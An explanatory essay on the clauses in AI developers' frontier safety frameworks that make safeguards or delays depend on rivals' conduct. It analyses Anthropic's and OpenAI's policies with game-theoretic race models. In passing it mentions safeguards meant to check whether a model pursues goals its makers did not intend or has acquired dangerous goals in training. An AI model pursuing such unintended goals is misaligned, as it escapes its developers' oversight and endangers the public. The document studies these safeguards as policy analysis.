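# Leading and trailing AI developers under safeguard-matching clauses

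## What a safeguard-matching clause is

A safeguard-matching clause is a provision in an AI developer's safety policy that makes the developer's safeguards, or whether it delays a model, depend partly on what rival developers do. An ordinary safety promise depends only on the developer's own model. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters that stop people from using it to build weapons, security that keeps thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and checks on whether it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

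These clauses appear in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes such a framework as a developer's plan for evaluating, monitoring and controlling its most advanced models before and during deployment. The central part is usually an if-then commitment. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one during 2025.

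Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks in their own rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. But most of the promises remain voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers keep them. A developer writes its own promises and can usually change them, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years.

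### Why a promise might depend on rivals

A developer that holds back loses ground to its competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies direct expenses, such as testing and research into social impact, and a less visible risk, that the company loses the advantage of being first. The first company can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. When one company cuts safety work to move faster, its expected position in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too.

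The strength of this pressure depends on how much a company gains by arriving first. Askell and colleagues concede that the gain may be small, since a company that comes second can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its customers. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

There is also a public safety argument, separate from the company's interests, that one firm's restraint may do little to reduce total risk. If three developers are building dangerous systems and one stops, the other two continue and may pick up its customers and staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

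This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, but that does not make it wrong. Williams and Freund largely accept it, but they object that Anthropic applies it too broadly. They say the company could have promised a minimum investment in safety goals, or board approval before it deploys its most capable models, whatever its rivals did. Promises that place little burden on the company do not need to depend on what rivals do. The case for such a condition is strongest when the burden is heavy, above all when keeping the promise means a long delay.

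A developer with a conditional policy can also hold back when no condition applies. Anthropic reserves that freedom in its policy, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A clause adds to such voluntary restraint an obligation, or a permission, that rivals can read in advance.

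### Three kinds of clause

A safeguard-matching clause requires a developer to match or exceed its rivals' safeguards. A hypothetical clause might read, "If a competitor protects a comparable model better than we protect ours, we will match its safeguards before our next release."

A match-down clause lets a developer loosen its requirements when a rival proceeds without comparable safeguards. Such a clause might read: "If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without protection, we may relax the security standard for our own."

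A lead-conditional clause obliges a developer to delay for safety only while it has a clear lead. Such a clause might read, "We will withhold this model until we can show that it is safe, for as long as no competitor is within six months of matching it."

A single policy can contain all three clauses, and real policies mix and hedge them. Under a match-down clause, the developer starts with demanding safeguards and may relax them. Under the other two, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them when the condition holds. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic moved from the first arrangement to the second in February 2026. If developers could see exactly what their rivals were doing, both arrangements might lead to the same safeguards. When they cannot, the starting point matters a great deal, because a developer keeps its initial safeguards if nobody can confirm the condition.

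### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain what such clauses could achieve. In a simple example, two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to keep or cut their safeguards. Alder's best response to a given choice by Birch is the option that leaves Alder best off if Birch doesn't change that choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

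Each cell in the table below shows Alder's payoff first and Birch's second. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch keeps safeguards | Birch cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder cuts safeguards | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch keeps its safeguards, Alder gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by cutting them. If Birch cuts its safeguards, Alder gets 0 by keeping and 1 by cutting. Alder therefore cuts in either case, and so does Birch, which faces the same payoffs. The only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each gets 1, although both would prefer the top left, where each gets 3. The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent. In AI development, to defect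 is to cut safeguards or speed up while the other developer holds back.

Competition over safety is not always a dilemma of this kind. It is one only if both developers are worse off when both cut safeguards than when both keep them, which depends on how likely disaster is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a race game. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each on average. Two who always develop unsafely earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Both players are therefore better off when both develop unsafely, until the chance of disaster passes about 13%. Below that figure they share an interest in going fast, and a promise to match each other's safeguards would benefit neither of them.

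The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. The relevant difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that a developer that cuts safeguards while the other keeps them does worse than if both keep them.

| Stag hunt | Birch keeps safeguards | Birch cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| Alder cuts safeguards | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

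Alder's best response is to match Birch, keeping its safeguards if Birch keeps its own (3 versus 2.5) and cutting them if Birch cuts (1 versus 0.5). There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both keep their safeguards and one in which both cut them, so restraint is now stable but not guaranteed.

Safeguard-matching clauses are meant to turn the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, into the second. A match-down clause could do this by having each developer promise to keep its safeguards unless the other cuts. If Alder cuts anyway, and Birch notices halfway through the period and cuts too, Alder earns at a rate of 4 for half the time and 1 for the other half, an average of 2.5. Birch earns at a rate of 0 and then 1, an average of 0.5. These averages are the payoffs in the second table. Birch has to respond quickly, because if it took more than two-thirds of the period to react, Alder's average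 would stay above 3 and the dilemma would remain. If the deterrent fails, the public also faces two developers with weak safeguards instead of one.

A match-up clause would work more through trust and reputation. A developer that has publicly promised to match good safeguards gives its rival some reason to expect a benefit from adopting them. Customers, staff or regulators may also penalize a developer that breaks its promise. In the first table, any penalty larger than 1 lowers the reward for cutting alone from 4 to below 3.

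The general strategy, as Askell and colleagues describe it, is to "solve" a collective action problem by changing it until mutual cooperation is rational. They also give a test for when cooperation is rational, which shows how much the change of game helps the developers cooperate. Let *p* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch keeping its safeguards. Alder should keep its own if its expected payoff from keeping them is higher than from cutting them.

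- In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping is worth 3*p* and cutting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which comes to 3*p* + 1. Cutting is always worth more, even if Alder trusts Birch completely.
- In the stag hunt, keeping is worth 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and cutting is worth 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Keeping is worth more once *p* exceeds one half.

Trust can decide whether players cooperate in a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues therefore call the stag hunt the easier problem, since any change to the payoffs or to trust that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety scenarios built on standard games, similarly treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A developer deciding whether to honour a matching clause is both racing for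 capability and choosing whether to adopt safe practices, so classifying its decision as one game or the other settles little. The analysis still needs a source for the payoffs, which may differ between developers.

### Leader, laggard and the gap between them

Both tables treat Alder and Birch symmetrically, so swapping their names changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states this assumption and then relaxes it. The dilemma remains if the two players have different payoffs, provided that each ranks the four outcomes in the same order as before. It can also remain when only one player keeps that order.

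Suppose a clause changes Alder's incentives so that it would get 2.5 by cutting safeguards alone, while Birch would still get 4 by doing so. Alder would now prefer to keep its safeguards if Birch did. But Birch does better by cutting, whatever Alder does. Alder can work this out, so it cuts too, and both end up with 1, as they would have without the clause. A clause that changes the incentives of only one developer, whichever one it is, may therefore achieve nothing.

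The leader is the developer with the most capable system at a given moment, and a laggard is any developer behind it. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the next developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calls the laggard a "follower" and defines the gap in its two-firm model as the difference between the firms' capability levels. In practice, people measure the gap in benchmark points or months, with a good deal of uncertainty. When a laggard overtakes the leader, the two swap roles, along with any commitments tied to being ahead or behind.

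There are reasons to expect a developer's position in the race to matter, but they do not all support the same conclusion. A leader has room to wait, though waiting uses up some of its lead. A trailing developer that cuts safeguards may overtake the leader, or it may add danger and still come second. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, because each then gains more by not returning the other's restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can do more to move its rivals towards better safety practices when it is ahead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

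A clause's wording can treat leaders and laggards unequally. For example, a lead-conditional clause by definition never obliges a laggard to wait. A clause that is worded the same for both can also treat them unequally if one gains more than the other by breaking it. Do safeguard-matching clauses bind leaders and laggards equally, or do laggards gain most from defecting and leaders from conditional restraint?

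## What published clauses require of a developer that is ahead, level or behind

Anthropic's promises about rivals are in "Commitments Related to Competitors", a one-page appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy (latest version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). The appendix has a lead-conditional clause for when Anthropic is ahead and two match-up clauses for when competitors have good safeguards. OpenAI's main clause is a match-down clause, and an older OpenAI promise covers the case where another developer is about to win the race.

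### Which models Anthropic's clauses cover

Only two of Anthropic's three clauses can oblige it to delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research and development. Models cross it if they become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the probable cause.

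The acceleration route applies only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, meaning two years of progress in one. Anthropic uses two baselines, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold improvement, so a year at double the rate would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

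In July 2026 Anthropic added that AI tools do not meet this test if they only offset a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI tools restored it, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, even though its research would depend heavily on AI.

The two clauses that can require delay also do not cover a model that could help people make biological weapons but does not accelerate AI research this much. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against that danger whatever its competitors do. These include filters on the model's answers and controls on which users can bypass the filters.

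Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already examined Anthropic's data from the summer. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were past the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the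 company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

It is unclear how the November finding affects the clauses. The phrase "highly capable" describes a model, but Anthropic based its finding on the pace of progress across models. The natural reading is that no released model is highly capable but that Anthropic expects to build one. That would be enough for the clause about being in the lead, provided the model is imminent, but the filing did not give a date.

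### When Anthropic is ahead

The lead-conditional clause applies if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will do so imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

The argument would have to cover a lot. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry describe what a developer should show at this level:

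- No user or team, even one with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.
- Employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, cannot use the model to do so either.
- The model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

Anthropic expects the first of these to require security at roughly level four of the five-level scale published by RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. The lead-conditional clause therefore makes them obligatory, but only while Anthropic has a large enough lead to wait.

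Even this standard depends partly on rivals. Anthropic would defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by each other. If Anthropic were in the lead and its competitors accepted enforceable rules, it would have fewer attackers to guard against and might finish its safety work sooner.

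The duty ends when Anthropic has its strong argument, or when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead, in which case it may proceed without the argument. If Anthropic is five months ahead and needs eight months to make its model safe, it might wait three months, decide that a two-month lead is no longer significant, and resume with five months of safety work unfinished. The size of the lead therefore limits how long the clause requires Anthropic to delay, however dangerous the model is.

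This duty is also easier for Anthropic to leave than to come under. It begins only when there is clear evidence about every competitor, but it can end if Anthropic's own belief changes. Anthropic can therefore stop waiting if the evidence later becomes ambiguous.

Anthropic also does not define "soon" or "significant". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The clause would rarely apply to Anthropic if "soon" covers a competitor that is three months behind, but it could apply often if "soon" means within a few weeks. A promise to wait while at least three months ahead, for example, would have made the threshold clear, though it would also have required a way to measure the gap.

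### When competitors have strong safeguards

Anthropic's second clause does not depend on its position in the race. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

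The safeguard-matching clause is the only one of Anthropic's clauses that can force it to delay when it is behind. If Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than those of the developers ahead of it, it would have to fall further behind while it improved them. Losing ground would end its duty under the lead-conditional clause, but not under this one. Anthropic has to reach its competitors' standard unless one of them turns out to be unsafe.

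That exception is large because the clause requires *all* the relevant competitors to have strong safeguards. Suppose Anthropic is level with four companies, and three of them have excellent protection while the fourth has almost none. Anthropic has no duty under this clause to match the three. A company that has not yet built a highly capable model can have the same effect if it will soon build one without adequate safeguards. The condition is also not met if Anthropic cannot tell how safe a competitor is.

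The comparison is with a competitor's overall safeguards, so Anthropic could make up for weaker monitoring with stronger security. This is sensible, because two companies can reach similar levels of safety by different methods, but it leaves much to judgment. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have to match the safest competitor or only a standard that all its competitors reach.

### When one competitor has a better safeguard

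The third clause, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", has a much lower bar. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a single competitor has adopted a measure that reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own equivalent, and when Anthropic could adopt the measure at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard.

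This clause covers all of Anthropic's models, including those below the automated-research threshold, and applies equally whether Anthropic is ahead or behind. Even if Anthropic were ahead, it might have to copy a better filter from a much weaker competitor. One careless rival would not cancel the obligation.

The clause does not necessarily require Anthropic to delay a release. If the improvement takes four months and a new model is ready in one, Anthropic can release the model and keep working on the improvement. The cost condition also limits the clause to relatively cheap measures, which a company would often have good reason to copy anyway. It is most likely to exclude expensive safeguards, which competition most discourages companies from adopting.

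### OpenAI's permission to loosen safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. These requirements apply whether OpenAI is ahead of other developers or behind them.

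The match-down clause is an exception to them. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It judges that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
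- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A developer that is alone at a capability threshold cannot use this exception, because no other developer has a system at that level. If OpenAI reaches High capability in biology six months before anyone else, it has to keep its full safeguards for at least those six months. If the next company to reach that level has weak safeguards, OpenAI will then have the option to weaken its own requirements. A developer that reaches the threshold second can have this option from its first day there if the leader's safeguards are weak.

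The condition about overall risk probably also favours a developer that is behind. Suppose a careless rival has released a model that can help someone make a known pathogen. A weaker or equal model from OpenAI, with slightly better safeguards, might add little to the danger, but a much stronger one could add a great deal because it might help with tasks that the rival's model can't do. So the further ahead OpenAI is, the harder it should be for it to show that lowering its safeguards is harmless.

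The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards above its rival's level, but still lets them fall most of the way there. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, suppose that OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 and a careless rival's are at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 if it met the other conditions, and so could a third company with the same clause. Neither could go below the careless rival, so the clause would not lead to an endless decline, but the least careful developer would still determine the minimum for everyone else.

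Anthropic used to have a similar clause with looser timing. A footnote in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic committed to acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government for regulation. Because the other developer only had to be about to pass the threshold, Anthropic could have used the footnote while it was still the only developer there, which OpenAI's clause does not allow a leader to do.

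### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a very different promise in its Charter of April 2018, which it still published in 2025. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

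OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a leading developer and help it would be the heaviest burden in any of these documents, and it applies only when OpenAI is behind. Anthropic's clauses would at most make Anthropic wait before competing again, whereas OpenAI would have to give up competing. The promise also addresses the problem that a cautious leader loses ground, since a leader that expected its nearest competitor to stop and help could take more time.

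But OpenAI would decide whether a competitor shared its values, took safety seriously enough, and was close to success. A company that had spent many billions of dollars on the race would have strong reasons to answer no to at least one of these questions. The promise also would not apply if the leading developer were careless, so OpenAI could keep competing when the race was most dangerous.

The Charter promise depends only on the project that is close to success, whereas Anthropic's strong-competitors clause requires every rival to be safe. The promise would still apply if a company in third place were careless, although stopping would then be riskier for everyone, because that company might overtake.

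### Rival-dependent wording at other developers

Google DeepMind used broader and vaguer wording in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It also said that whether it adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This works like a match-down clause, but without OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts, announce the change and keep safeguards stronger than the rival's.

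Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a model's risk level depended partly on what competitors had released. A model reached the highest level, at which Meta would stop development, if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan and Meta could not reduce that risk enough. The first model with some dangerous ability would meet this definition, but a later one might not if a competitor had already released an unprotected model with the same ability. The definition therefore restricted a leading developer much more than a trailing one, although it mentioned neither.

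Anthropic uses a fixed baseline when it considers whether a model can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons. It compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a careless release by a competitor in 2026 would not change the comparison.

Other documents mainly set standards for the developer's own model. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets numerical thresholds, including that a deployed model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. As written, such standards apply equally to leading and trailing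 developers, though a leader will usually have to meet them first.

### Duties by position

The table below shows what the published clauses require of Anthropic and OpenAI in each position, assuming that the developer's own model has crossed the relevant threshold. A "clear leader" has no rival at that threshold or about to reach it. "Weak" includes rivals whose safeguards the developer cannot confirm, except in the OpenAI framework column, where OpenAI must confirm that the safeguards are weak.

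| Position | Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | All strong | Delay until it can show that risk is contained, or its lead is no longer significant | Keep full safeguards | No duty |
| Clear leader | At least one weak | Same as above | Keep full safeguards | No duty |
| Level | All strong | Match or exceed rivals' safeguards, and delay if necessary | Keep full safeguards | No duty unless a rival is close to AGI first |
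| Level | At least one weak | **No duty to delay** | May loosen safeguards on four conditions | No duty unless a safety-conscious rival is close to AGI first |
| Behind | All strong | Match or exceed rivals' safeguards, and delay if necessary | Keep full safeguards | Stop competing and assist, if the leader is close to AGI |
| Behind | At least one weak | **No duty to delay** | May loosen safeguards on four conditions | Stop competing and assist, if the project close to AGI is safety-conscious |

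Anthropic's upleveling clause can apply in any row, but it never requires a delay. The two rows for a clear leader are the same because a rival without a dangerous model cannot trigger Anthropic's strong-competitors clause or OpenAI's exception, however poor the rival's safeguards are.

The most important case the clauses leave uncovered is a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic cannot then show that it has a clear lead, so the lead-conditional clause does not apply, and it cannot show that every competitor is safe, so it has no duty to match the ones that are. This may well be the normal situation once several companies have highly capable models, because Amodei believes the US companies are close and the burden of proof covers every competitor.

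Anthropic left the gap deliberately. Its argument about pausing alone is a reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but it does not justify exempting Anthropic from matching three careful companies because a fourth is careless. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised to match the median competitor or to delay for a limited number of weeks.

The gap does not leave Anthropic completely free. Its unconditional plans still apply, and so do its rules about what it calls marginal risk analysis. This is the argument that a company's own models add relatively little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. Anthropic has to do several things if it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead:

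- describe what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- explain how the comparison affected its decision
- set out the benefits of continuing
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision alone.

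These rules make it harder to quietly use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse, and they give the board and the trust a chance to object. Unlike OpenAI's match-down clause, they do not set a minimum for safeguards relative to the competitor's. OpenAI's framework, however, does not require the company to campaign for regulation before loosening its safeguards.

Anthropic also remains free to pause. It made this explicit in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers found the earlier text unclear, and described the change as a clarification. The current wording goes slightly further, because Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the clauses do not cover. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 was a voluntary step of this kind. Lotz reports that the company took it proactively, mainly to secure its model weights and improve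 alignment.

### Commitments or statements of intent

A sceptic could read these clauses as a description of what the companies hope to do. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, whether the lead is significant, how safe its competitors are, and whether it has matched them. It calls the clauses "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. It commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers whether it followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

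Anthropic can change the clauses too. The board must approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. There is no minimum notice period, so a leader that faced a damaging delay could remove the obligation and announce the removal on the same day.

Still, Anthropic presents the clauses as firmer than the goals in its safety roadmap, which it says are "not hard commitments", and it writes that it "will delay" in two of the three scenarios. At least 200 employees see its full risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must also give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments. A clear breach would be difficult to hide from all these people, so the larger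 problem is that few breaches would be clear under the clauses' wording.

Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A conditional clause may be the strongest promise Anthropic would keep, and it may still lead a competitor to abandon a stronger one.

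Anthropic defends the clauses by saying they may help avoid an "inadvertent 'race to the bottom' on safety", provided that other developers take safety seriously and show it in ways outsiders can check. The word "inadvertent" suggests a stag hunt in which companies cut corners only because they wrongly expect their rivals to. A public promise could help correct that expectation, even if nobody can enforce the promise.

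Amodei describes a second way for good practice to spread, without a clause. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible.

Neither mechanism helps much in the close race with one weak rival. If a company has decided to cut its safeguards to catch up, Anthropic's clauses give it no reason to stop. The clauses also excuse Anthropic from matching the competitors that have kept their safeguards.

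## How the size of a lead and enmity set safety in a one-shot race

To judge what a safeguard-matching clause would change, we need to know how much safety developers would choose without one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this choice mathematically. In the model, when developers know each other's capabilities, the capability gap and how much the laggard minds losing determine how safe the winner's system is.

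### The rules of the race

Each developer has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. The developer makes a single choice, its safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The developer with the highest score builds the first powerful system. That system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

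Each developer's payoff is:

- 1 if its own system succeeds
- 1 − *e* if a rival's system succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a developer doesn't care who wins as long as the system is safe. At *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety share one scale, so the gap measures the lead relative to the time complete precautions would take. If complete precautions would take either developer ten months, a two-month lead is a gap of 0.2. If they would take only two months, the same lead is a gap of 1.

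### Why the leader cuts its safeguards

Say Alder leads Birch by Δ (delta), and both know it. Birch can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below Alder's. If Alder chooses *s*, Birch therefore has two options worth considering:

- It can win with safety just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
- It can let Alder win, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*.

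Overtaking is better for Birch if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. Alder can therefore raise its safety as far as *s* = Δ/*e* without losing the race, and choosing less would add risk for no benefit. When Δ is at least as large as *e*, Alder can be completely safe without being overtaken.

When *e* = 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, Birch would overtake Alder if Alder chose a safety level of 0.5. Birch could win with a safety level just under 0.3 and expect a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for losing. If Alder chose 0.25, Birch would get at most 0.05 by overtaking and exactly 0.05 by losing, so it would have no reason to try.

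Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model and also worked out the laggard's choice, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's safety level. With *e* = 0.8, the results are:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 87.5% |
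| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0% |

The laggard is more reckless than the leader, but it loses, so its system cannot cause a disaster. All the danger comes from the leader, which cuts its safeguards because of what the laggard could do. An observer who saw only the outcome might not guess that a rival's threat explained the winner's carelessness.

Both developers would prefer a safer race. At a gap of 0.2, Alder expects a payoff of 0.25 and Birch expects 0.05. If both took complete precautions, Alder would get 1 and Birch would get 0.2. But Birch could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8, so Alder cannot rely on Birch to stay careful.

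### How enmity changes the result

With the gap fixed at 0.2, the leader's safety depends on enmity alone:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Months of precautions, if complete safety takes ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 10 |

At maximum enmity, where the laggard thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader can spend exactly its two-month lead on precautions. At lower enmity it can spend longer than its lead and still win, because the laggard would rather let a fairly safe leader win than take the risks needed to beat it. Anthropic's lead-conditional clause never requires a delay longer than the lead. In this model, that limit would be right only if Anthropic's closest rival felt maximum enmity.

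Armstrong and colleagues give every developer the same enmity, but the *e* in Δ/*e* is the laggard's. If developers' enmities differed, the leader's own would not affect its safety level. Even if Alder were happy to see a careful Birch win, it would do better by winning at Δ/*e* than by letting a less careful Birch overtake. So only the laggard's goodwill makes the race safer. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success applies when OpenAI is the laggard, so it binds the developer whose enmity matters. A laggard certain to keep such a promise would act as though its enmity were zero, and the leader could take complete precautions.

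Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the related conclusion that a careful developer becomes less careful when its rival has less to fear from a disaster. They argue that democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do, and show that a democracy would choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

### What raises or lowers enmity between companies

Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two sources of enmity between states. One is existing hostility. The United States probably would not have taken the same risks to build an atomic bomb first if its rival had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. The other is the size of the prize. Even bitter rivals have little reason to take great risks to build the next model of fighter jet first, because losing that race would do them little harm.

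For companies, the prize probably matters more. If the winner takes the whole market and a company cares only about profit, defeat and disaster both leave it with nothing, so *e* is 1. Enmity is lower if second place is profitable, or if the people who run the company care about surviving a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would allow complete domination of the losers, and enmity should be lower if it would not. But enmity depends on what the laggard believes, and a company that expects to lose its customers, staff and funding may act as though it faced complete defeat.

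Fear of disaster also lowers enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a race between states in which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*. If we shift and rescale these payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a win 1, we get the older model's payoffs with *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*), although the paper presents the possibility of a very large *C* as a departure from that model. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), raising *C* from 0 to 4 lowers enmity from 1 to 0.2. At a gap of 0.2, this raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to complete safety.

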